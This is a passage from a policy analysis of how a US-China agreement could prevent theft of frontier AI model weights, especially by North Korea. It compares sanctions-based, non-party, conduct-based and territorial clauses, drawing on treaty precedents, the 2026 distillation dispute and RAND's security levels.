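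Washington could also agree to lift the sanctions. According to the UN record of the meeting that adopted Resolution 2270, Japan's ambassador, Motohide Yoshikawa, said the Council was prepared to suspend or lift them depending on North Korea's behaviour. If President Trump and Kim Jong Un made a deal that ended the sanctions in return for limits on missiles, the AI clause would end too, even though North Korea's hackers would be as skilled as before. Washington did something similar in 2008, when it took North Korea off its terrorism list to save a nuclear inspection deal. Drafters could keep the clause from lapsing by referring to the Council's measures "as in force on the date of signature".

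Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Resolution 2397 required governments to send home all North Koreans earning income in their countries by December 2019, yet North Korean IT workers were still operating from China and Russia years later. Russia voted for the embargo on North Korean weapons and then bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. A government that breaks an explicit ban on buying missiles is unlikely to strictly enforce a ban on transferring model weights.

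Outsiders also know less than they did about who is breaking the rules. From 2009, a panel of eight experts, one of them Chinese, investigated violations for the Council. Its mandate covered North Korea's sanctions evasion in general, including cyber theft. China could not easily dismiss reports that its own expert had helped to write. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and China abstained. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, made up of eleven governments, took over much of the work, but China is not a member.

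The sanctions remain in force and the Council's committee still exists, although the panel has ended. But if the United States claimed that weights had reached the Reconnaissance General Bureau through a Chinese broker, no UN body would be able to investigate. The two governments would need their own way to establish the facts. Without one, the United States would make the accusation, China would deny it, and the clause would not resolve the dispute.

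### The dispute over Iran

A clause about sanctioned states also assumes that governments agree which states are under sanctions. In 2025 they stopped agreeing about Iran.

The Security Council had lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Under a provision known as snapback, if a participant in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which can normally block sanctions, could instead bring them back.

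Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September with only four votes in favour, including China's and Russia's. A last attempt to delay the sanctions' return by six months failed a week later. The three European governments and the United States have treated the sanctions as back in force since the end of September. China and Russia argued that the notice was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October, China, Russia and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the UN's special restrictions on Iran had ended with it.

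In 2020 the United States claimed that it could still trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, although it had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed. Washington announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other country continued to treat them as lifted.

Washington would count Iran as a covered state under the sample clause, but Beijing would not. If a Chinese company then supplied a frontier model to an Iranian institute, the two parties would disagree about whether a breach had occurred, even if they agreed on the facts. The clause could therefore cause a dispute about Iran before anyone had applied it to North Korea.

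The sanctions on North Korea have no snapback or end date, so that exact argument can't be made about them, but others could. When Vladimir Putin visited Pyongyang in June 2024, he said that the UN's restrictions on North Korea should be revised, and a future Russian or Chinese government could argue that they had lost their basis. Drafters could reduce the risk by listing the relevant resolutions by number, which would fix the meaning for North Korea and leave Iran for separate negotiation. The numbers would also make the target fairly obvious, even without the country's name.

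### A list of names

The most direct clause would name the recipients:

> Each Party shall take reasonable measures to keep frontier model weights within its jurisdiction from reaching, by any means, a State or organisation named in Annex A. The Parties shall add and remove names by mutual consent.

A named list is easy for a company to use because its staff can check a customer against it without reading UN resolutions. It also avoids the dispute over Iran, because a country is either in the annex or it isn't. The hard part is deciding who controls the annex.

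If each party could add names alone, the United States could list Chinese companies it suspects of helping North Korea, and China could list American agencies or Taiwan. Requiring both parties to consent prevents this but gives each a veto, so China would have to agree to list North Korea. Once North Korea was on the list, China could not remove it without American agreement, which is a stronger guarantee than the American terrorism list offers.

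A sanctions list that depends on consensus can change slowly, as the UN's North Korea committee shows. In 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear devices, the committee held four informal consultations and did the rest of its work in writing (UN Security Council, 2016). In January 2022, China and Russia held up an American request to add five North Koreans to the list after missile tests. That spring the United States also proposed listing Lazarus Group, in an early version of the resolution that China and Russia vetoed in May. China had accepted the listing of the group's parent agency in 2016, but it did not support listing the group itself in 2022.

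China would resist an annex that named its ally North Korea, and it could easily cite American and South Korean practice in reply. Garcia points out that the Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 does not name North Korea or any other hostile state. South Korea's first national cybersecurity strategy, in 2019, did not treat state-sponsored hacking as a major risk, which Garcia tentatively attributes to the diplomacy then under way with the North. A more hawkish government named North Korea as the greatest cyber threat in 2024. Whether either ally names North Korea depends partly on whether it hopes to negotiate with the North. China could object that Washington wanted a lasting agreement to name a country that its own strategy had left out.

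A better version would use UN sanctions lists that China has already approved. Annex A could cover "any person or body whose assets the Security Council has ordered Members to freeze". That phrase would include the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main hacking agency, as well as Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which are on a separate UN list. One rule would then cover the agency and the terrorist groups, and nobody would have to call North Korea a terrorist or rogue state.

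The listing also extends to some of the bureau's helpers. For the names it added in Resolution 2321, the Security Council also covered people acting on their behalf or at their direction, and entities they own or control, "including through illicit means". That wording could cover a front company, an IT worker under orders, or a new unit inside the bureau, such as the AI hacking centre that the news site Daily NK reported in March 2025.

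The imported list still might not cover an IT worker who answers to a different ministry, and it would not cover a state university that obtained weights for research. China could accept that the bureau was listed and still deny, as North Korea does, that Lazarus Group or Kimsuky belonged to it. The list would also remain hard to update. But it is a more precise way to identify the organisation most likely to steal a frontier model than any label Washington uses by itself.

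### Limits on trade with outsiders

A third kind of clause restricts dealings with every country that hasn't joined the agreement, whether or not that country is sanctioned or listed. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. The United States and China are parties to it, but North Korea has never signed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from transferring chemical weapons to anyone. Because some chemicals that can be turned into weapons also have ordinary uses, it sorts them into three schedules with different trade rules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin. Parties may transfer these only to one another, in small quantities and for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both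 mustard gas and some inks. Parties have not been allowed to trade these with non-parties since April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a party may sell them to a non-party if the buyer's government certifies what they are for and promises not to pass them on.

These rules apply to North Korea simply because it stayed out. They also apply to Egypt and South Sudan, which never signed, and to Israel, which signed but did not ratify. China did not have to accuse an ally of anything when it accepted them. An AI version might read:

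> No Party shall permit the transfer of frontier model weights to a State that is not a Party to this Agreement, or to anyone acting for such a State, and each Party shall take reasonable measures to prevent such States from obtaining them by any other means.

The chemical rules have not disarmed North Korea. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and VX, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, killed Kim Jong Nam in 2017. North Korea's chemical industry can make many of the ingredients. The country has no comparable ability to train frontier models, so a limit on outside supply might matter more for AI. But smuggling tonnes of chemicals is much harder than copying a file.

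An AI agreement could follow the pattern of the three schedules by banning all transfers to non-parties of the few models with the most dangerous abilities, allowing transfers of less capable models with a certificate, and leaving ordinary models unrestricted. A certificate from North Korea would provide little assurance, because its government denies that its hackers exist.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

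The fullest AI proposal with a non-party clause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the training of more powerful models until researchers know how to make them safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

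Article I of their draft bars every party from developing superintelligence. It also allows only parties to own and use chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and "Non-Parties are denied such access". Parties must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent others from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* explains that signatories need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. This would still be a large commitment for China, because it could not obstruct American measures against a North Korean project that the coalition considered dangerous.

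Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, meaning that the coalition's technical body is expected to allow them unless there is a reason not to. Sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. Other advanced chips may go to non-parties only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The draft counts as advanced any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reward for joining. Their draft lets outsiders rent computing power in member countries, where the coalition would monitor its use, but they suggest that the parties could later ban that too.

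The draft contains no duty to protect model weights from theft. Weight security appears in an appendix of steps that governments could take now, which recommends better protection of AI projects against "terrorists or rogue states". The draft omits the duty because Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about the next, more powerful model, and building one takes huge numbers of chips that inspectors can count. They note that many models are already public and that nobody can stop people from using them, but the draft would prohibit further large-scale training of those models.

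The draft would barely affect a thief who wants to use an existing model to rob exchanges. Its inspections cover groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that is enough to hold a model almost ten times the size of the largest LLaMA, although a working system needs some of the memory for other things. A stolen model of that size could run on equipment too small for the inspections to cover, even in a member country.

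The draft could also create a new target for theft. Under Article IV, parties must give the coalition's technical body copies of models from monitored training runs on request, including the finished model. The body would have to maintain "robust security practices", but the draft sets no standard for them. Models under the draft's training limits would be less capable than today's best, so a theft from the body might matter less. Still, negotiators of an agreement against model theft should be wary of collecting many developers' weights in one place.

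Article XII of the draft allows a party to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against any state that is building superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. Scher and colleagues thus use a state's status to decide whether it may have chips, and its conduct to decide whether the coalition may attack it. This is sensible because sanctions and trade rules must be clear in advance about whom they cover, while no state should be attacked for failing to sign a treaty.

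### Harmless outsiders and insincere members

A non-party clause affects every country outside the agreement, whatever its reasons for not joining. If the United States and China signed a bilateral agreement, Britain, Japan and South Korea would all be non-parties, and an American company could not put its best models on servers controlled by a British government agency. The parties could exempt friendly countries, but they would have to agree on which ones, which would amount to another named list. Opening the agreement to all countries would work better, although small countries might then have to join and pay for compliance just to keep using models they had no intention of misusing.

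Taiwan would be the most awkward case, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing would not let it join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest the arrangement used for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan follows the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party and accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other governments could then treat it as a member for practical purposes. A clause written to stop North Korean theft would therefore first require a settlement about Taiwan, and the United States and China agree even less about Taiwan than about North Korea.

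Published weights are a problem for all three clauses. When a Chinese company posts a model's weights online, anyone can download them, including North Koreans. If publishing counts as letting weights reach a covered state, each clause would forbid the open release of frontier models, which is the business strategy of several leading Chinese developers. If it doesn't count, a developer could lawfully make available to North Korea the same kind of weights that the agreement requires others to protect. Beijing would almost certainly insist on an exemption for published models, and the agreement would then protect only models whose owners keep them closed.

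A non-party clause also stops restricting a country once it joins the agreement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade no longer applied to it. Joining brought in international inspectors, who supervised the destruction of the chemicals Syria declared, most of its arsenal. But investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, so membership is poor evidence of good faith.

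North Korea could make the same choice. Joining a pact against model theft might require only a promise it could break undetected, and would give it lawful access to weights. Scher and colleagues anticipate that states may join, acquire technology and leave, and they cite North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. Their Article XV requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

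That remedy suits chips, which inspectors can count and remove, but a state that had received a model's weights could surrender one copy and secretly keep another. Drafters would have to prevent the problem when a state joins, for example by giving new members weights only after several years of inspections, and only for models whose loss the other parties could tolerate.

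## Clauses that define the forbidden conduct

An agreement could also forbid the theft itself without naming the thief's country. The treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking apply to any person who commits the act, regardless of nationality or employer, and their parties promise to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. A similar clause on model theft would cover an officer of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a private criminal and a dishonest employee in the same words. China could sign it without judging North Korea.

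A developer usually learns that someone copied a file before it learns who did it. Under an "any person" clause the unauthorised copying is enough, so American police could ask for Chinese help on the first day, whereas a status-based clause would apply only once investigators had linked the thief to a covered country. A court would still need proof that a particular person did the copying, but it wouldn't need legal attribution to a government. North Korea wouldn't need to consent either, because the duty to prosecute falls on the governments that signed.

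A neutrally worded clause does little about hackers who stay in Pyongyang. American prosecutors have charged several North Korean hackers since 2018, and as far as the public record shows, none has stood trial. The clause matters more for people who work abroad. In 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States on money-laundering charges. North Korea broke off diplomatic relations with Malaysia in response, so Chinese officials would know that neutral wording doesn't prevent North Korea from reacting angrily to an arrest.

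### What the definition has to include

The drafters would have to decide which weights to protect. The simplest test is the amount of computing used in training. The American export rule of January 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but exempted published models. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss dangerous models. A test of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in banking software, would identify dangerous models more directly, but each government would have to trust the other's results. Triolo expected the first US-China talks to look for agreement on "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The AI passages that the two governments published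 that month do not define the term.

A thief can also alter the stolen weights. A little further training changes nearly all of them slightly, and storing them less precisely makes the file smaller. Either change produces a different file, but the model's abilities stay almost the same, so the definition has to include weights derived from stolen ones.

"Theft" is an awkward name for copying a model's weights, because the developer still has the original. In 2012 an American appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from the bank Goldman Sachs, partly because the law in question covered stolen goods and he had taken nothing physical. A ban on "copying without permission" avoids that argument, but it needs to specify whose permission counts. If it required only "lawful authority", a North Korean officer could answer that his own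 government had authorised him. Permission should therefore come from the developer or from the law of the country where the weights are kept, so that police there could still copy them in a lawful search.

People can end up with stolen weights without knowing it. Thousands downloaded LLaMA after someone posted it, and many may not have known that it was posted without Meta's permission. A recipient should be guilty only if he knows the weights were stolen. The clause should also cover someone who learns this later and keeps using them, since a stolen model remains useful long after the theft.

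The following clause puts these elements together. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> 1. Each Party shall make it a crime for any person, whether or not acting for a State, intentionally:
>
> (a) to copy protected weights without the permission of their developer or a legal order from the State where they are kept;
>
> (b) to obtain, keep, use or pass on protected weights, knowing that someone copied them in this way; or
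>
> (c) to order, pay for or knowingly assist any of these acts.
>
> 2. "Protected weights" are the weights of a model that meets the tests in Annex B, if their developer has not published them, and any weights derived from them.
>
> 3. Training a model on another model's answers is not copying weights.

North Korean IT workers are hard to classify as state or non-state actors, but this clause would not require anyone to classify them. A worker whose employer lets him use the weights commits the crime if he takes a copy away, whether his superiors ordered it or he meant to sell it. A broker who buys the copy from him falls under paragraph 1(b), and an officer who sent him falls under 1(c).

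### The convention on nuclear material

The closest precedent is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments agreed on in 1979 and strengthened in 2005. The amended text, in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), requires each party to punish theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraudulent obtaining of nuclear material. It also covers attempts and people who organise or direct others to commit these offences.

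These offences don't depend on who the thief is. The theft offence also doesn't require a wish to hurt people, the requirement that keeps model theft out of most definitions of terrorism. Under Article 11A, a government can't refuse extradition solely because the thief had political motives. But Article 11B lets it refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for his nationality or political opinions. Beijing could use that ground to refuse to extradite a North Korean.

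The rule on recipients is narrower. Receiving or possessing nuclear material without lawful authority is an offence under Article 7(1)(a) only if it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage. That condition makes sense for plutonium, which is dangerous to handle. An AI agreement with the same condition would excuse most buyers of stolen weights, because storing a file doesn't injure anyone.

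The 2005 amendment also added an exclusion for military forces on official duty, nearly identical to the one in the nuclear terrorism treaty of the same year. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would probably exempt the Reconnaissance General Bureau's officers. Drafters could avoid this by following the 1979 text, which had no such exclusion.

The amended convention also excludes material used for military purposes. This exclusion would weaken an AI agreement more than a nuclear one. A government can store its weapons plutonium apart from its civilian plutonium, but a developer may sell the same model to hospitals and the armed forces, and every copy has the same weights. If military use ended protection, many of the models most worth stealing would lose it. Drafters could instead exclude military computer systems, so that the developer's own copy stayed protected.

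The parties adopted the amendment by consensus, and it took effect on 8 May 2016, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circular *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). China and the United States have both reported on how they carry it out, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. North Korea has joined neither the convention nor the amendment, the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) show. Washington and Beijing have therefore already agreed, without North Korea, to punish theft of nuclear material by anyone. That agreement was relatively easy because neither has much reason to steal the other's plutonium, whereas both have good reason to want the other's best AI models.

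### The cybercrime convention signed in Hanoi

North Korea signed the newest treaty against hacking, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia proposed the convention in 2017, as Tech Policy Press notes, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed at the two-day ceremony. Việt Nam News' *Countries sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hà Nội ceremony* shows North Korea's ambassador to Vietnam, Ri Sung Guk, signing. China signed the same day.

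The United States did not sign. Human rights groups and technology companies had warned that governments could use the treaty's powers to collect and share electronic evidence against critics and security researchers. A year later, the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, still did not list the United States, Japan or South Korea as signatories on its page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. North Korea therefore has no duty yet to carry it out, though signing a treaty obliges a government not to defeat its purpose.

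The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) contains the text. Several of the offences would cover parts of a weight theft:

| Article | What it makes a crime | Use against a weight thief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Intentional access to a computer system "without right" | Covers a hacker who breaks in, even if he copies nothing | A party may require that the intruder defeat security measures |
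| 11 | Obtaining or selling passwords for use in a break-in | Covers a broker who sells an employee's login | Parties may opt out of much of the article |
| 13 | Causing someone a "loss of property" through data or deception | Covers weights as property, which includes intangible assets | The developer still has its copy |
| 17 | Obtaining, possessing or using the proceeds of a crime | Covers a buyer of stolen weights | The buyer must know of the crime when he receives them |

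Article 7 is the most useful of these against an outside hacker. It is weaker against a North Korean who holds a job at the developer under a false name, because his employer gave him his login. A prosecutor could argue that he had no right to access he obtained by fraud. That argument would fail in a country where access is a crime only if the intruder defeats security measures, and Azerbaijan has declared that it will require this.

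Article 17 is a good template for a rule against receiving stolen models. It lets courts infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a buyer who paid a stranger in cryptocurrency for an unreleased American model could hardly claim that he suspected nothing. But when the theft took place abroad, Article 17 applies only if the act was a crime both there and in the prosecuting country.

The articles that define these offences make no exception for soldiers or spies, but North Korea could still sign without planning to give up hacking. The convention requires governments to outlaw cybercrime, but these articles don't bar governments from committing it themselves. Article 21(8) also leaves legal defences to each country's own law, so Pyongyang could treat a break-in on official orders as lawful.

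### Who decides in the Proliferation Security Initiative

The American-led Proliferation Security Initiative applies a conduct test to governments as well as individuals. President Bush launched it in 2003, the year after the United States had to release the ship *So San* and its cargo of North Korean missiles. Participants cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Their commitments are voluntary, and no treaty backs them. The initiative began with 11 countries, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 102 participants.

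The Proliferation Security Initiative's founding document, the *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), covers shipments to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". Including both avoids the difficulty with Bessent's phrase. The document defines these states and groups as those that are trying to develop or acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that sell, receive or help to transfer such weapons or related materials. North Korea meets both tests.

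The test about developing weapons could also describe the United States, which is modernising its nuclear arsenal. American ships are not at risk because another condition limits the states of concern to those that "the PSI participants involved establish should be subject to interdiction activities". The governments taking part in an operation therefore decide whose conduct counts, and the result is close to an American list of rogue states.

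China has not joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, and has questioned whether stopping other countries' ships is legal. South Korea also stayed out for years to avoid provoking the North. It joined in May 2009, a day after North Korea's second nuclear test. Pyongyang called this a declaration of war, though the initiative's principles don't mention North Korea.

A conduct test in an AI agreement would raise the same question of who applies it. If each government could decide for itself that someone had stolen weights, Washington might accuse a Chinese developer before it caught any North Korean thieves. If the two governments had to decide together, Beijing could protect Pyongyang by disagreeing. The criminal clause avoids some of these problems by leaving each case to a court, though Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and Beijing has little trust in American indictments.

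### A rule for everyone's spies

The main objection to a conduct-based clause is that it would cover American and Chinese spies as well as North Korean ones. The United States and China both run large hacking operations, and neither has ever promised to stop spying on the other.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which newspapers reported in 2014, described how the U.S. National Security Agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, a Chinese network equipment maker, and copied the source code of some of its products. Its aims included learning whether the equipment could help China spy and using it for American spying. The agency would presumably also want the weights of a Chinese model that could find flaws in American systems. Chinese agencies have the same reason to want American models.

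How much the objection matters depends on whom the clause binds. Criminal laws against hacking seldom restrain a country's own spies. The main American computer crime statute exempts authorised activity by American intelligence agencies, and other countries protect their officers similarly. A clause like the sample could therefore work like current hacking laws, with each government prosecuting the other's spies when it can catch them. Both governments could accept that, but it would leave every government, including North Korea's, free to order thefts.

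A clause forbidding governments themselves to steal weights would close that gap, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept one. There is a reasonable case for it, because each country might gain more from the other's restraint than it gave up. American developers have the most to lose from theft, and Chinese developers have more to lose as they catch up. But neither country could check that the other had stopped, and both would lose a way to learn how dangerous the other's models are, which intelligence agencies exist partly to find out. They would also be accepting these limits in order to bind North Korea, which wouldn't sign anyway.

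### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

In 2015 the United States and China agreed to limit hacking without giving up espionage. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions that summer over Chinese theft of company secrets. During Xi's state visit in September, the presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The governments also set up a ministerial dialogue, to meet twice a year, and a hotline for disputed requests for help with investigations.

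The final phrase, about intent, made the promise possible. Obama said that day that the United States "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), so he was giving up something his government claimed not to do. Both sides could still spy for national security. A few months earlier, American officials had discovered that hackers, whom they privately identified as Chinese, had taken the personnel records of millions of federal employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke of the operation with some admiration. The promise would not have forbidden the theft, because the records had no commercial use.

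The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins, but said it began in mid-2014, before the promise. The South China Morning Post reported that in November 2018 the NSA official Rob Joyce said China was violating the agreement, but acknowledged that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year. The US Trade Representative's office found that Chinese hacking had become more frequent and sophisticated since March 2018, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

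Another reading, from a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, is that Beijing always intended to keep stealing and only wanted to stop getting caught. If so, the early fall was in the theft that American investigators could see. All of these accounts come from the American side, and the official complaints of 2018 came when Washington was using Chinese theft to justify tariffs.

The test of intent makes a violation hard to prove. A stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and a state-owned manufacturer, and outsiders cannot see which one the thief meant to help. In 2018 Inside Cybersecurity quoted a view that even the trade office's long report on Chinese practices did not clearly establish a breach. Asked about it, the State Department cited no specific violation and said it was monitoring China's adherence.

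The same test would work poorly against North Korea. Its hackers steal to fund the government and its weapons, and the country has few companies that compete abroad. An officer who copied a model to rob cryptocurrency exchanges would not intend to give any company an advantage, so the 2015 wording would not cover the theft, but it would forbid a Chinese agency from copying the same weights for a Chinese developer. A promise in those terms would restrict China more than North Korea, even if both countries signed it.

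Drafters could use a different test of intent, such as a ban on theft meant for robbing financial companies or attacking hospitals and power grids. Neither Washington nor Beijing would lose much by accepting that. But the thief's purpose would become clear only when the model was used, and North Korea could say it had taken the weights to study them, as intelligence agencies everywhere do.

### Exempting the parties, or forbidding only transfer

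Washington and Beijing could keep a broad ban on theft and agree not to apply it to each other. The agreement might bar parties from bringing claims over the acts of another party's government. Countries often limit claims under a treaty without rejecting its rules. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified the cybercrime convention on condition that other parties could not take disputes about it to the International Court of Justice.

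With that exemption, the rule would forbid theft by anyone but have consequences mainly for countries outside the agreement. Like the limits on trade with non-parties, it would depend on a country's status. British and Japanese agencies would face claims that American and Chinese agencies would not, and North Korea could gain the exemption by joining. The parties could limit the exemption to countries with their own frontier models. That would exclude North Korea for now, but it is also a test of status, and a country that had stolen a model and trained it further might claim to qualify.

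The ban could instead let governments steal each other's weights but forbid them to pass the weights to anyone else. This is easier to accept because an agency that has stolen a powerful model usually wants to keep it secret. The ban would bar others from supplying North Korea and, if North Korea signed, would bar it from selling a model to criminals. It would not cover the most likely danger, which is that North Korea's hackers steal a model and use it themselves.

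The ban on transfer also raises the question of whether any recipients should be exempt. American agencies share intelligence closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Washington wanted to let them examine a stolen Chinese model, it would need an exception for allies. Beijing would then want one for its own partners, which include North Korea. To exclude North Korea, the agreement would have to list the acceptable recipients, and the two governments would again have to decide which countries they trust.

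A ban on particular uses, such as attacking financial systems, would not need any of these exceptions. Qi proposed cooperation of that kind in his reply to Chan. Such a ban would cover both governments and criminals without restricting ordinary spying. But it would apply only after the weights had been stolen, when nobody could recover them, so it could supplement a rule against theft but not replace one.

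### The quarrel over distillation

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted a ban on theft by anyone, they would disagree about what counts as theft. Their dispute in 2026 is over distillation, in which a company sends another developer's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company does not copy the other model's weights and uses only answers that a paying customer would get. Developers also often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

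In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its AI model Claude. It said they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the model. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. The figures come from the accusers, which compete with the companies they accused.

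Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) treats this conduct as industrial-scale theft. It recommends export restrictions on the three companies and, if necessary, later sanctions on the companies and the people responsible. But it concedes that whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a "novel question" in American law. It considers a charge of unauthorised access more direct, because the companies used fraudulent accounts. Article 7 of the cybercrime convention would raise the same issue of authorisation, since a Chinese court might decide that someone who opened and paid for an account had a right to use it.

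An obvious objection to the accusation of theft is that American companies trained their models on books and websites, often without permission, and are still fighting copyright cases over it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The Just Security article answers that the Chinese companies used deception and that copyright owners can sue in American courts. It also stresses that the accused laboratories are in "an adversary nation" and have links to its armed forces. That last argument is about who took the data, so it makes the taker's status part of the definition of theft.

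China's Commerce Ministry had already accused Washington of double standards over distillation. TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* quotes a blog affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which criticised Anthropic around the same time and rejected definitions of AI safety "unilaterally imposed by a single country or company". Beijing would probably object to an American definition of theft on the same grounds. TNW also reported that Washington planned to raise distillation during Xi's September visit, but the AI passages that the two governments published afterwards don't mention any kind of theft.

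Paragraph 3 of the sample clause excludes distillation because China would be unlikely to sign without that exclusion. American developers would object that the agreement left out the one kind of taking they have publicly accused Chinese companies of. If the clause didn't mention distillation, each government would decide for itself whether it was covered, and the first case under a clause written with North Korea in mind would probably concern Moonshot or DeepSeek.

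A separate ban on using false identities to gain access to a model might be a compromise. It would cover large-scale distillation through fake accounts and North Koreans who pose as foreign job applicants or customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, so ordinary Chinese users also reach them through intermediaries and borrowed identities. If Beijing agreed to the ban, it would be promising to punish its own citizens for getting around an American company's refusal to serve them.

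## Duties that apply whoever the thief is

Washington and Beijing could also make promises only about their own conduct and territory, without describing the thief. Each government would require its developers to guard frontier model weights, stop anyone under its authority from passing the weights on, and act against thieves who operate from its territory. None of these duties depends on who would receive the weights, so a negotiator could accept them without taking a view on North Korea.

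Resolution 1540 already contains duties that apply whoever the thief is. Its definition of a non-state actor matters for the paragraphs about helping and punishing such people, but paragraph 3 doesn't use the term. It orders every state to account for, secure and physically protect weapons materials, so a laboratory has to lock its plutonium away from a foreign intelligence service as well as from a criminal gang.

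### How capable a thief to guard against

A duty to guard weights needs a standard, because a developer can always spend more on security. RAND (2024), an American research institute, proposed a set of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 specialists, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. It first sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind a single operation. The grades do not depend on the attacker's nationality or legal status. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

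| Grade | Resources for one operation, up to about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; also insiders, who have less money but more access | Well-known criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
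| OC4 | 100 experienced people, a year, $10 million, with a state's legal cover and infrastructure | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

By these definitions, North Korea's main hacking groups most plausibly belong in OC4. RAND cites an estimate, based on a defector's 2015 account, that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that figure is annual, it would pay for 40 to 80 operations at OC4's budget limit, while a single OC5 operation could cost more than the whole year's budget. RAND also lists "candidate placement" among the ways to steal weights. A North Korean who gets a job at a developer under a false name belongs in OC3 as an insider, so one government's thieves can fall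 into two grades.

RAND's experts then estimated how feasible each of 38 methods of attack would be for each grade. RAND used their estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold off attackers in the matching grade. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that meets SL3 could therefore be fairly safe from terrorists but still vulnerable to methods that an intelligence service can use.

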